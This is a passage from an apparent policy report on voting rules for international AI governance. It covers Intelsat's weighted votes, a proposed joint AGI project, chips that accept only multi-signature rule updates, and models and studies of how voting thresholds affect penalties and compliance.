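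Trade penalties would work best against a country whose companies need foreign customers. They might fail against the United States or China, because excluding either would be costly for its trading partners, and some governments would probably grant exceptions. They would also do little about military AI, which the proposal does not cover and which a government can develop without selling anything abroad.

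## Voting in a joint AI project and over rules built into chips

The draft AI treaties rely on governments to carry out decisions, so a country that loses a vote can still disobey and risk the penalty. A vote takes effect more directly if the voters own the technology together, or if the hardware accepts only rules they have approved. Intelsat's members voted on satellites they jointly owned, and a proposed international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) uses Intelsat as a model. A separate proposal would have AI chips check for the signatures of several governments before accepting a new rule.

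### How Intelsat's votes worked

The UK Foreign Office published Intelsat's 1964 founding agreement in *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member paid a share of the costs, called its quota, and held the same share of the satellites and the votes. Ground stations needed approval from Intelsat's governing committee to use the satellites, so the committee could refuse access without asking any government to impose a sanction. A member that was three months late with a payment lost its rights automatically.

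| Members | Votes in 1964 |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| European members together | 30.5 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5 |

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, but the agreement itself lists 61.0.

The committee tried to act unanimously. When it could not, most decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had alone. For fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, supporters had to hold at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, or 73.5 votes in total. The other members had only 39, so none of these matters could pass without the United States, and the United States needed about a third of those 39. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply 8.5. Britain, France or Germany alone could supply the other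 four, but a united Europe could block the decision.

For the choice of satellites for the first global system, and the budgets, contracts and launches needed for the early phases, the extra requirement fell after sixty days to 8.5 votes, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan held together. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not stop them. On other important matters, such as the charges for using the satellites, the requirement stayed at 12.5. The quorum also required 8.5 votes more than the largest member held, so a European walkout could not have prevented a meeting.

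New members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, and existing members' shares shrank in proportion. At that limit the United States would have had about 50.6 per cent, still enough to block any decision. Canada, Australia and Japan together would have had about 7.1 per cent, so the United States would have needed another partner to pass a decision, though not necessarily a European one.

According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The United States also had influence beyond its votes, because an American company, Comsat, managed the system.

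### How the United States gave up its majority

In 1964 the United States accepted that INTELSAT's members would negotiate permanent arrangements later. Those arrangements took effect in February 1973, and the text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The arrangements based votes on members' use of the satellites, but capped any one governor's share at 40 per cent and divided the excess equally among the others.

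A substantive decision by the new Board of Governors needed the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. Suppose the Board had 20 governors and the United States held 40 per cent of the votes. The other 19 could not reach two thirds without it, but any 17 of them could approve a decision as all but three of the governors. The United States now needed three allies to block a decision.

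The United States could have prevented this change because it still held more than half of the quotas. The interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, and the new one needed the consent of two thirds of the members, holding two thirds of the quotas.

Forethought explains that American negotiators had traded long-term influence for a quick agreement and control over the early decisions. By 1973 Intelsat had chosen its type of satellite and achieved global coverage, so losing the majority mattered less than it would have in 1964.

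### The proposal for a joint AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for developing AGI, which it defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence with each other, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips.

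The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty. Votes would depend on shares in the project. Companies could buy shares too, but would get no votes.

| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
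| Other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing", which have kept to the training limit and not attacked members | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. According to an introduction to the *Forethought series* on the project, letting the United States "call the shots day to day" makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which values developers train into the AI, when to deploy a model, whether to release its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), treaty amendments, and enforcement.

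The United States could veto any of these decisions, including enforcement against itself or a cut in its own share. Any four founders could also block a major decision. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal requires only two thirds of the votes, without separate approval by the founders.

That omission could remove most of the check on American power. If all shares count towards the total, the United States needs the support of another 14.7 per cent, almost all the other founders' shares. If only voting shares count, the threshold becomes easier to reach as companies buy non-voting shares. Once companies had bought 22 per cent of the project, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 votes, exactly two thirds. It could then take major decisions alone under the draft treaty, but not under the rule in the main proposal.

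The draft is also unclear about what happens when a vote fails. A two-thirds vote decides whether a country is in good standing, and a country without that status would be shut out of AI trade. As with the certificates that Trager and colleagues proposed, a failed vote would let the country keep trading if the vote were on removing its status, but would keep it shut out if the vote were on granting it.

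### Physical checks on the leading state

Forethought proposes restraints on the United States besides votes, because a US government that took over the data centres after building AGI could ignore votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

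The treaty would let the United States veto the release of the weights, but under the encryption rule, six of the other eight founders could decrypt them without American consent. To match the treaty, the encryption rule would have to require that consent too. The rule may also work only once, since anyone who copied the decrypted weights would no longer need the other founders' cooperation.

The proposal does not specify how many founders would have to agree to use a kill switch. If one were enough, New Zealand could stop the whole project during a dispute, and so could someone who stole its access codes. If six had to agree, a single error would be less dangerous, but the United States could resist a shutdown by winning over three other founders.

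### Excluded states and concentrated power

The proposal concedes that its small membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that a larger founding group may not be feasible and that the likely alternative is for the United States to control AGI alone. Countries outside the project would receive some of its profits, access to its less dangerous models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would have little or no say in the decisions on which these benefits depend.

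China could join later but could not be a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to chip production, to make Chinese membership more likely. China might still prefer to build its own AGI rather than join a project the United States controls, and Forethought accepts that a project without China could lead to a race or a conflict.

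A monopoly on AGI would also give one project enormous power. Forethought treats this as a serious drawback, but argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than one democracy acting alone, since each member would fear the others and demand safeguards. This argument is persuasive if the alternative is an American government monopoly, but less so if it is several regulated companies, none of which might control AGI alone. A monopoly might still be safer if competition led those companies to neglect safety, because a single project could slow down without losing its lead.

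*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* suggests leaving AGI development to corporations with shareholders in many countries, under government rules and international agreements. It argues that this would include more people and be more practical than a project like Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. Foreign shareholders would gain a financial interest, but their votes would not necessarily restrain the government of the country where the company operates.

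The promise to renegotiate may be the weakest part of the comparison with Intelsat. The AGI project would adopt permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. In the 1960s, all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. But AGI could make the leading country much stronger, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to give up influence. Its allies would have more bargaining power before the project succeeded than afterwards, so they have good reason to insist on the founders' approval and the physical checks from the beginning.

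### Chips that accept only approved rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how governments could build such checks into AI chips. Each chip would carry a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This "guarantee processor" could prove to outsiders how someone had used the chip, or block computations that broke agreed rules. For example, it might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

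Governments would change the rules by signing an update with secret digital keys. The chip would accept the update only if it carried enough valid signatures, so a country that lost the vote could not keep its existing chips on the old rules. It could still make chips without the guarantee processor if it had the factories, but other countries would have time to respond. No country can currently make the most advanced chips by itself.

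The system depends on every government trusting the hardware. A hidden flaw could let the country that designed a chip ignore the rules, or switch off another country's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device could contain two guarantee processors, supplied by rival blocs, and should lock if the two give different results. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised chips.

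Some rules would be hard to put into a chip. Whether a computation is harmful often depends on what someone later does with the result, which the chip cannot detect. Governments would therefore still need to carry out some inspections and track where the chips were.

### Every state's approval or seven out of ten

The chips could require a signature from every participating state with approval rights, or from a large fraction of the participants. Cryptographers call the second arrangement *k-of-n*, because signatures from any *k* of the *n* key-holders are enough.

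| | All ten must sign | Any seven must sign |
|---|---|---|
| States needed to block an update | 1 | 4 |
| States that others can outvote | None | Up to 3 |
| Lost keys that would prevent all updates | 1 | 4 |
| Keys a thief needs to approve a false update | 10 | 7 |

A missing signature has the same effect as a refusal, as under any rule that counts all members.

Requiring every state's approval protects each state from abuse by the others. Under the seven-key rule, seven governments could sign an update that disabled the other three governments' chips. An ordinary treaty body could order the three to shut down their chips, but they could refuse. Since the update would take effect automatically, a state would have more to lose from being outvoted, so the usual trade-off between the risk of exploitation and the effort of reaching a decision favours a higher threshold.

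A major power has a further reason to want its own right of approval. Aarne and Petrie warn that a country with a strong army that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use force while it still can. A lasting say over the rules could reassure it. Holding one key among ten would reassure it less, since seven other key holders could change the rules against its wishes. Governments could compromise by requiring seven signatures, including those of the United States and China, but this would give both countries a veto like that of the Security Council's permanent members.

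The argument for letting a large majority override one state is that the state might cheat. Suppose one government secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules. If the others discover this, they may want an update that repairs the flaw or loosens the limits on their own chips. If every state must sign, the cheater can refuse and leave everyone else bound. Under the seven-key rule, it would need three allies to block the update. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this happening could make rules built into chips unacceptable to important states.

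They compare this with an agreement in which chips only report how people use them. If one country broke that agreement, the others could stop complying at once, so the cheater would gain less of a lead. Built-in rules are more useful where even a short violation could cause a catastrophe or give one side a decisive advantage, because they prevent a sudden rush to break the agreement. The seven-key rule would let the others recover from cheating more easily, but it would expose three honest states to a hostile majority.

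### When approval runs out

If a set of rules has no end date, a failed vote on an update leaves it in place. Governments could instead give each set of rules a limited lifetime. Aarne and Petrie include this among their options, along with extensions when states disagree and a basic set of rules to fall back on. With a limited lifetime, the chips' behavior when the rules expire matters as much as the number of signatures.

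Suppose the ten states approve rules that expire on 31 December, and only six sign the renewal.

| Default | What happens on 1 January | Who benefits from the failed vote |
|---|---|---|
| The old rules continue | The chips work as before | States that prefer the old rules |
| The chips stop | Every chip under the rules shuts down | States that depend least on those chips |
| Basic rules apply | Existing services might continue while large training runs stop | States that want to slow AI development |

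If four of the ten states withhold their signatures and the old rules continue, they have blocked a change. If the chips stop instead, the same four states have shut down hospitals' and companies' computers around the world. If all ten states had to sign, one government could do this alone.

Continuing under the old rules avoids that danger, but a fixed limit on training would weaken over time, as it would under MIRI's draft treaty. A state that benefits from the weaker limit has no reason to approve a stricter one.

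If chips stop working by default when their licences expire, every side has a reason to negotiate before the deadline. Aarne and Petrie describe such a system, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' computing power by withholding an operating licence. They expect countries to use this power rarely, but think it would help a country that was behind in AI persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. The threat is more credible if a refusal affects only the rival's chips, because a country will hesitate to shut down its own. The country under threat might try to break the chips' locks, or attack before the licences expired.

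Stopping the chips also gives the greatest advantage to a country that cheats successfully. Its altered chips could ignore the expiry date as easily as any other rule, so if it could block renewal, it would be the only country whose advanced chips still worked. Under the seven-key rule, it would need three other states to refuse too. If renewal required everyone's approval, it could block renewal alone, which is another argument against requiring unanimity when the default is a shutdown.

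Falling back on basic rules would reduce these risks. Ordinary services could continue, while a new training run above the limit would need current approval. The states would have to agree on the basic rules at the start and make them hard for a later majority to change. They would also need chips that could reliably distinguish a large training run from ordinary use, even if someone split the training into smaller jobs to disguise it.

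A licence could also expire for particular chips rather than for all of them. If a government claimed to have lost a shipment of chips, other states might suspect that it had hidden them in a secret data centre. Refusing to renew the licences for the missing chips would make those chips useless if their locks still worked, without affecting chips whose location the government could prove.

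## One violation under each voting rule, and the evidence across organisations

International bodies have used their voting rules on disputes as different as meat labels and sarin attacks, so their records do not show how the same case would turn out under each rule. To make the rules easier to compare, suppose that the technical body of a 15-member AI organisation reports that a powerful state is hosting a prohibited training run. Eleven members favour a penalty, the accused state and one ally oppose it, and two members abstain.

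### The same votes under nine rules

Some results depend on who holds a veto or extra votes. The comparison assumes that:

- under the Security Council rule, the accused is a permanent member with a veto, and its ally is not
- under weighted voting, the accused has 20 per cent of the votes, its ally 5 per cent, the two abstainers 5 per cent together, and the eleven supporters 70 per cent
- under grouped voting, the accused, its ally and one supporter form a group of leading AI developers, and a majority of that group can block a decision
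- the two-member council consists of the accused and a rival that favours the penalty

| Rule | Result | Result if the accused cannot vote |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of those voting | Passes, 11 to 2 | Passes |
| Two thirds of those voting | Passes (needs 9 votes) | Passes |
| Two thirds of all members | Passes (needs 10 votes) | Passes |
| Consensus | Fails | Fails, because the ally still objects |
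| Security Council rule | Fails, because the accused vetoes it | Passes |
| 85 per cent of weighted votes | Fails, with 70 per cent | Passes, with 87.5 per cent of the remaining votes |
| Grouped voting | Fails, because two of the three developers oppose it | Passes, because the other two developers are split |
| Reverse consensus | Takes effect, because 11 members refuse to stop it | Takes effect |
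| Two-member council | Fails | Passes, because the rival decides alone |

The penalty fails under five of the nine rules, although nearly three quarters of the members want it. Taking away the accused state's vote reverses four of those five results, but it would reverse fewer if that state's ally were stronger. An ally with a permanent seat could veto the penalty, as the United States has done for Israel and as Russia has done for Syria.

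The three majority rules give the same result, but the accused could change that result more easily under some than others. It might offer investment or access to its AI models to supporters who agree to abstain. If the rule requires two thirds of all members, two such deals are enough. If it requires two thirds of those voting, the accused needs eight, because seven would leave a vote of 4 to 2, which still passes. Under a simple majority it needs nine, which would produce a tie.

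Even if all 15 members had equal votes, the 85 per cent rule would require 13 of them to approve a penalty, so any three could block it.

*Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) shows that the Security Council's voting rule, including the veto, is equivalent to a weighted vote in which each permanent member has seven votes, each elected member has one, and a resolution needs 39 of the 45. If one permanent member withholds its seven votes, the other fourteen members have only 38. The threshold is about 87 per cent, close to the 85 per cent that lets the United States block major decisions at the IMF. The main difference is that the United States could lose its IMF veto if its share of the votes fell far enough, whereas the Charter names the Council's permanent members. The equivalence holds only if nobody abstains, because a permanent member can abstain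 without blocking a resolution.

### Missed violations and false accusations

States choosing a voting rule do not know how members will vote in a future case or whether the accusation will be true. A rule can fail by letting a violator escape or by punishing an innocent state. A small probability model shows how often each error would occur.

Suppose each member judges the evidence independently and supports a justified penalty with probability 0.9, as in the example of enlarging MIRI's two-member Council. A penalty that needs 10 of 15 votes then passes about 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent in a council of two that needs both votes.

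If each of *n* members supports a penalty with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *j* of them support it is C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*. The chance that the penalty passes is the sum of these chances for every *j* from the threshold up to *n*.

The same formula applies to a false accusation, but each member is less likely to support a penalty. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) uses it this way for an alliance voting on whether to retaliate. The paper defines "deterrence credibility" as the chance of retaliation after a real attack, and "escalation risk" as the chance of retaliation when the adversary did not attack. The table below assumes that each member supports a penalty for a false accusation with probability 0.3.

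| Rule | Justified penalty takes effect | False penalty takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of 2 | 81% | 9% |
| All members of 5 | 59% | 0.2% |
| 8 of 15 | Over 99.9% | 5% |
| 10 of 15 | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| 12 of 15 | 94% | 0.01% |
| All 15 | 21% | Almost never |
| Reverse vote: 12 of 15 needed to stop it | Almost always | 70% |
| Reverse consensus: all 15 needed to stop it | Almost always | 99.5% |

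Requiring 10 of 15 votes is better than requiring both votes in a council of two, both for catching violators and for protecting innocent states. In the larger body, a few members can misjudge the evidence without changing the result. In the council of two, one mistake lets a violator escape, and two mistakes punish an innocent state.

Within the body of 15, a higher threshold prevents more false penalties but lets more violators escape. The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. Missing a training run that leads to a catastrophe could be far worse than suspending a country's chip imports by mistake, since members can lift a suspension. That favours a fairly low threshold for such suspensions. A military strike on a data centre would be much harder to undo, so a mistaken accusation would matter more.

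Reverse votes almost never let a violator escape, but they give an innocent state little protection, so it matters more who examines the accusation before the vote. If a technical body first dismissed four out of five false accusations, the share of false accusations that led to penalties under reverse consensus would fall from 99.5 to about 20 per cent. The WTO's panels provide this kind of check, which the snapback procedure for Iran lacked.

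### Why alliances change the results

The model overestimates how often guilty states are penalised because it assumes the accused votes impartially. If the accused is one of the 15 members and always votes no, a justified penalty that needs 10 votes still passes 99 per cent of the time, but one that needs unanimity never passes.

Loyal allies make a much larger difference. Suppose the accused has four allies that will oppose a penalty whatever the evidence. A two-thirds majority requires 10 votes, so all ten remaining members must support the penalty, which happens only 35 per cent of the time. A simple majority requires eight of those ten, so the penalty passes 93 per cent of the time. A violator with four allies could therefore escape a penalty in about two cases out of three under the two-thirds threshold, even though that threshold seemed almost perfect when all members were independent.

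Alliances can also make false penalties more likely. Members of an alliance often share intelligence, so they may all make the same mistake. Suppose the 15 members form three blocs of five, and each bloc always votes together. Each bloc then makes a single decision, still with a 0.9 chance of supporting a justified penalty and a 0.3 chance of supporting a false one.

| Rule | Justified penalty: independent members | Justified penalty: three blocs | False penalty: independent members | False penalty: three blocs |
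|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 15 | 99.8% | 97% | 0.4% | 22% |
| All 15 | 21% | 73% | Almost never | 3% |

When members vote in three blocs, two blocs are enough to reach the ten votes needed for a penalty, so an innocent state can be punished if just two blocs judge wrongly. Unanimity also becomes easier to reach because only three blocs have to agree. The number of members therefore matters less than the number of independent judgments behind their votes. An AI body could increase the number of independent judgments by letting experts from several countries examine the evidence separately.

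These alliances are hard to measure from voting records. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) counts how often pairs of Security Council members voted yes together. France and the United Kingdom did so 1,153 times, and the United Kingdom and the United States 1,147 times. But China also voted yes with each of those three countries more than 1,000 times. These totals are a poor measure of loyalty, because governments negotiate over drafts beforehand and often drop the ones that face a veto. Votes on contested drafts would be a better measure, although there are fewer of them.

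### Which organisations choose which rule

States choose the voting rules of the organisations they create, although the invented case takes the rule as given. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) classifies the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45 per cent used majority voting (including qualified majorities), 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting.

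Blake and Payton then used a statistical model to estimate how an organisation's founding membership and subject affected the choice of voting rule. For an organisation that had no major power among its founders and did not deal with security or economics, the predicted chance of a unanimity rule was about 50 per cent with five founders, about 25 per cent with 15, and almost zero with more than 40. The decline makes sense because each extra member adds another possible veto under unanimity.

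An organisation's subject also affected its predicted voting rule. A focus on security raised the predicted chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points. The predicted chance of weighted voting was 76 points higher for banks and investment funds, and 30 points higher for organisations that regulate a commodity such as oil. Banks need large contributors and commodity organisations need large producers or consumers, so these countries can demand more votes in return for joining. Having a major power among the founders raised the chance of weighted voting by eight points. The founders' level of democracy made no clear difference.

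These findings conflict for an AI organisation, because a global membership makes majority voting more likely and a security role makes unanimity more likely. If the organisation depended on a few countries for advanced chips and computing power, it would also resemble the commodity organisations, and those countries could demand extra votes.

Blake and Payton recorded the voting rule that each organisation's main body uses for ordinary substantive decisions, and left out exceptional matters such as admitting new members. Their data therefore may not show how an organisation votes on punishing a member. The EU, for example, passes most laws by qualified majority but needs unanimity to find a serious breach of its values.

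### How much power states give up

*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) measures *pooling*, or how far states have given up their individual vetoes, in 72 organisations in 2010. The score depends on the voting threshold, whether decisions bind members, and whether members must ratify them. It covers six areas: policy, the budget, unpaid contributions, admission, suspension and changes to the founding treaty.

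In a regression comparing the scores, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, organisations with more members had more pooling, and those that dealt with more subjects had less. With other factors held at their average, an organisation with a single task typically departed from unanimity in three or four of the six areas, while one responsible for 20 policy areas typically did so in only one of the six.

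Hooghe and Marks attribute the second result to governments' fear of political trouble at home. A government can predict fairly well how a postal organisation might affect its voters, but it is much harder to predict what an organisation with a broad mandate might decide later. By this reasoning, an AI body that only limited large training runs would have a better chance of gaining majority voting than one that also dealt with jobs, copyright and military AI. But a narrow mandate does not remove the difficulty, because a limit on training could affect a country's whole economy and armed forces.

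A later dataset, described in *From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017), shows more directly how states treat penalties. It gives 76 organisations a score for each year from 1950, or from their founding if later, to 2010. A score of 0 means that each state kept full control, and 1 means that a simple majority could bind them all. Before adjustments, consensus scores 0.33 and a qualified majority 0.66. The final score averages the scores for the rules on starting a decision and on taking it.

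| Type of decision | Average pooling score |
|---|---|
| Setting the budget | 0.44 |
| Admitting a member | 0.36 |
| Making policy | 0.31 |
| Dealing with unpaid contributions | 0.31 |
| Changing the founding treaty | 0.21 |
| Suspending a member | 0.14 |

States gave up the least control over suspension, which supports the expectation that more coercive decisions need more votes. The median score for suspension was zero. Even a rule that let any member propose a suspension but required the others to approve it by consensus would score about 0.17, so the median suggests that many organisations had no collective procedure for suspending a member. The IAEA, where two thirds of the General Conference can suspend a member, scored near the top.

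These scores reflect more than voting thresholds, because Hooghe and colleagues reduce them for policy and budget decisions that do not bind members. A non-binding policy adopted by majority vote scores 0.25, less than a binding policy adopted by consensus, even though no single state can block the majority vote. The scores make sense as a measure of how much control states give up, but an organisation with a low score is not necessarily prone to deadlock.

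The dataset gives mixed support to the argument that an AI body should start with advice and gain stronger powers later. Between 1950 and 2010, pooling increased in 37 organisations, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 27. The pooling score of one organisation for international rail transport rose from 0.04 to 0.54. But most of the organisations with the highest scores had extensive pooling from the beginning and changed little afterwards. Majority powers can therefore grow, but founders who want strong ones should not count on later members to add them.

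### Consensus, problem-solving and compliance

Evidence about what voting rules achieve is weaker than evidence about which rules states choose. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein surveyed people working at international organisations. According to Forethought, respondents rated organisations with consensus rules as less able to solve problems. They gave higher ratings to regional organisations, those with independent staff, and those where diplomats deliberated. They also tended to see organisations as more legitimate if they were regional, if diplomats deliberated, or if companies, campaign groups and other outsiders had access.

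The result fits the arithmetic of consensus, but the survey measured opinions, not whether problems were solved. People who have spent months negotiating with one stubborn government may blame the voting rule for a disagreement that a majority vote would not have settled either, because the outvoted government could have refused to carry out the decision. The findings on deliberation suggest that how members negotiate also matters, whatever the rule.

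The number of agreements reached is also a poor test of consensus. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) examines the meetings of the Antarctic Treaty countries, where any member with a vote can block a decision. In 2025 they adopted a new management plan for an emperor penguin colony at Amanda Bay, but still disagreed about special protection for the species. The plan's adoption shows that no voting member objected strongly enough to block it, but not how much any country gave up or whether the members would have accepted a more demanding measure. The paper also notes that members with the same power to block may have very different reasons to use it.

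Blake and Payton argue that states are most likely to comply with unanimous decisions, because a government that did not intend to comply could have blocked them. They expect less compliance under majority voting, although a government that loses one vote may still comply because it hopes to win others. They expect the least under weighted voting, where small members can rarely influence the result. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* makes a similar argument. Both arguments are based on governments' incentives, not on measurements of what governments did.

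Compliance can also be high because the rules demand little. Suppose an organisation considers ten rules. Under unanimity, members adopt only the three that demand little of anyone, and every government obeys them. Under majority voting, they adopt eight, but the outvoted states ignore two. Compliance is 100 per cent under unanimity and 75 per cent under majority voting, yet majority voting produces six rules that governments follow instead of three. Whether that is an improvement depends on which rules the outvoted states ignore. For example, a limit on AI training might achieve very little if every country except the leading developer obeyed it.

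### When little is at stake

The biggest obstacle to comparing voting rules is that states do not adopt them at random, which statisticians call a selection problem. States accept rules that make it easy to outvote them mostly where losing a vote would do them little harm. When decisions threaten their security or economy, they usually insist on a veto or do not join.

Suppose a researcher found that governments obeyed majority decisions on postal services more often than unanimous decisions on arms control. Governments may obey postal rules because these rules are easy to follow and useful to everyone, which is also why governments accepted majority voting on them. The finding would not by itself show that majority voting increases obedience. Giving the arms control body the postal organisation's voting rule could drive away its most important members without making the others more obedient.

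The bias can also run in the opposite direction. States may demand unanimity on the most difficult subjects, where any organisation would struggle, so some of the poor results blamed on consensus might come from the difficulty of the subject. This could affect the survey's finding about problem-solving unless the organisations compared faced equally hard problems.

Formal rules also don't always show how organisations decide. Lockwood Payton points out that almost all international organisations have official voting rules, but many often decide by consensus. A study that classifies such an organisation by its treaty may credit majority voting with agreements that members reached without a vote. But classifying it only by practice would miss the pressure that a possible vote puts on objectors.

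Comparing the same organisation before and after a rule change can reduce these problems. When the WTO replaced the GATT, for example, the subject and many of the members stayed the same, but the losing state could no longer block a ruling. But the founders added a court of appeal and new trade obligations at the same time, so a change in compliance could have several causes. They may also have agreed to stricter enforcement because they already expected to comply.

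Another approach is to compare proposals that passed by one vote with similar ones that failed by one, since the cases may differ little except in the result. But sponsors usually count their votes in advance and withdraw proposals that would narrowly fail, so the few that still go to a vote may be unusual.

A better test would be a rule change made for reasons unrelated to the case. The Soviet boycott of the Security Council in 1950 came close, because it began months before the Korean War and for a different reason. The Council supported South Korea during the boycott and deadlocked on the war after the Soviet Union returned. The episode is good evidence that the veto changed what the Council could decide, but much weaker evidence about whether states would have obeyed, because the governments that sent troops already wanted to resist the attack.
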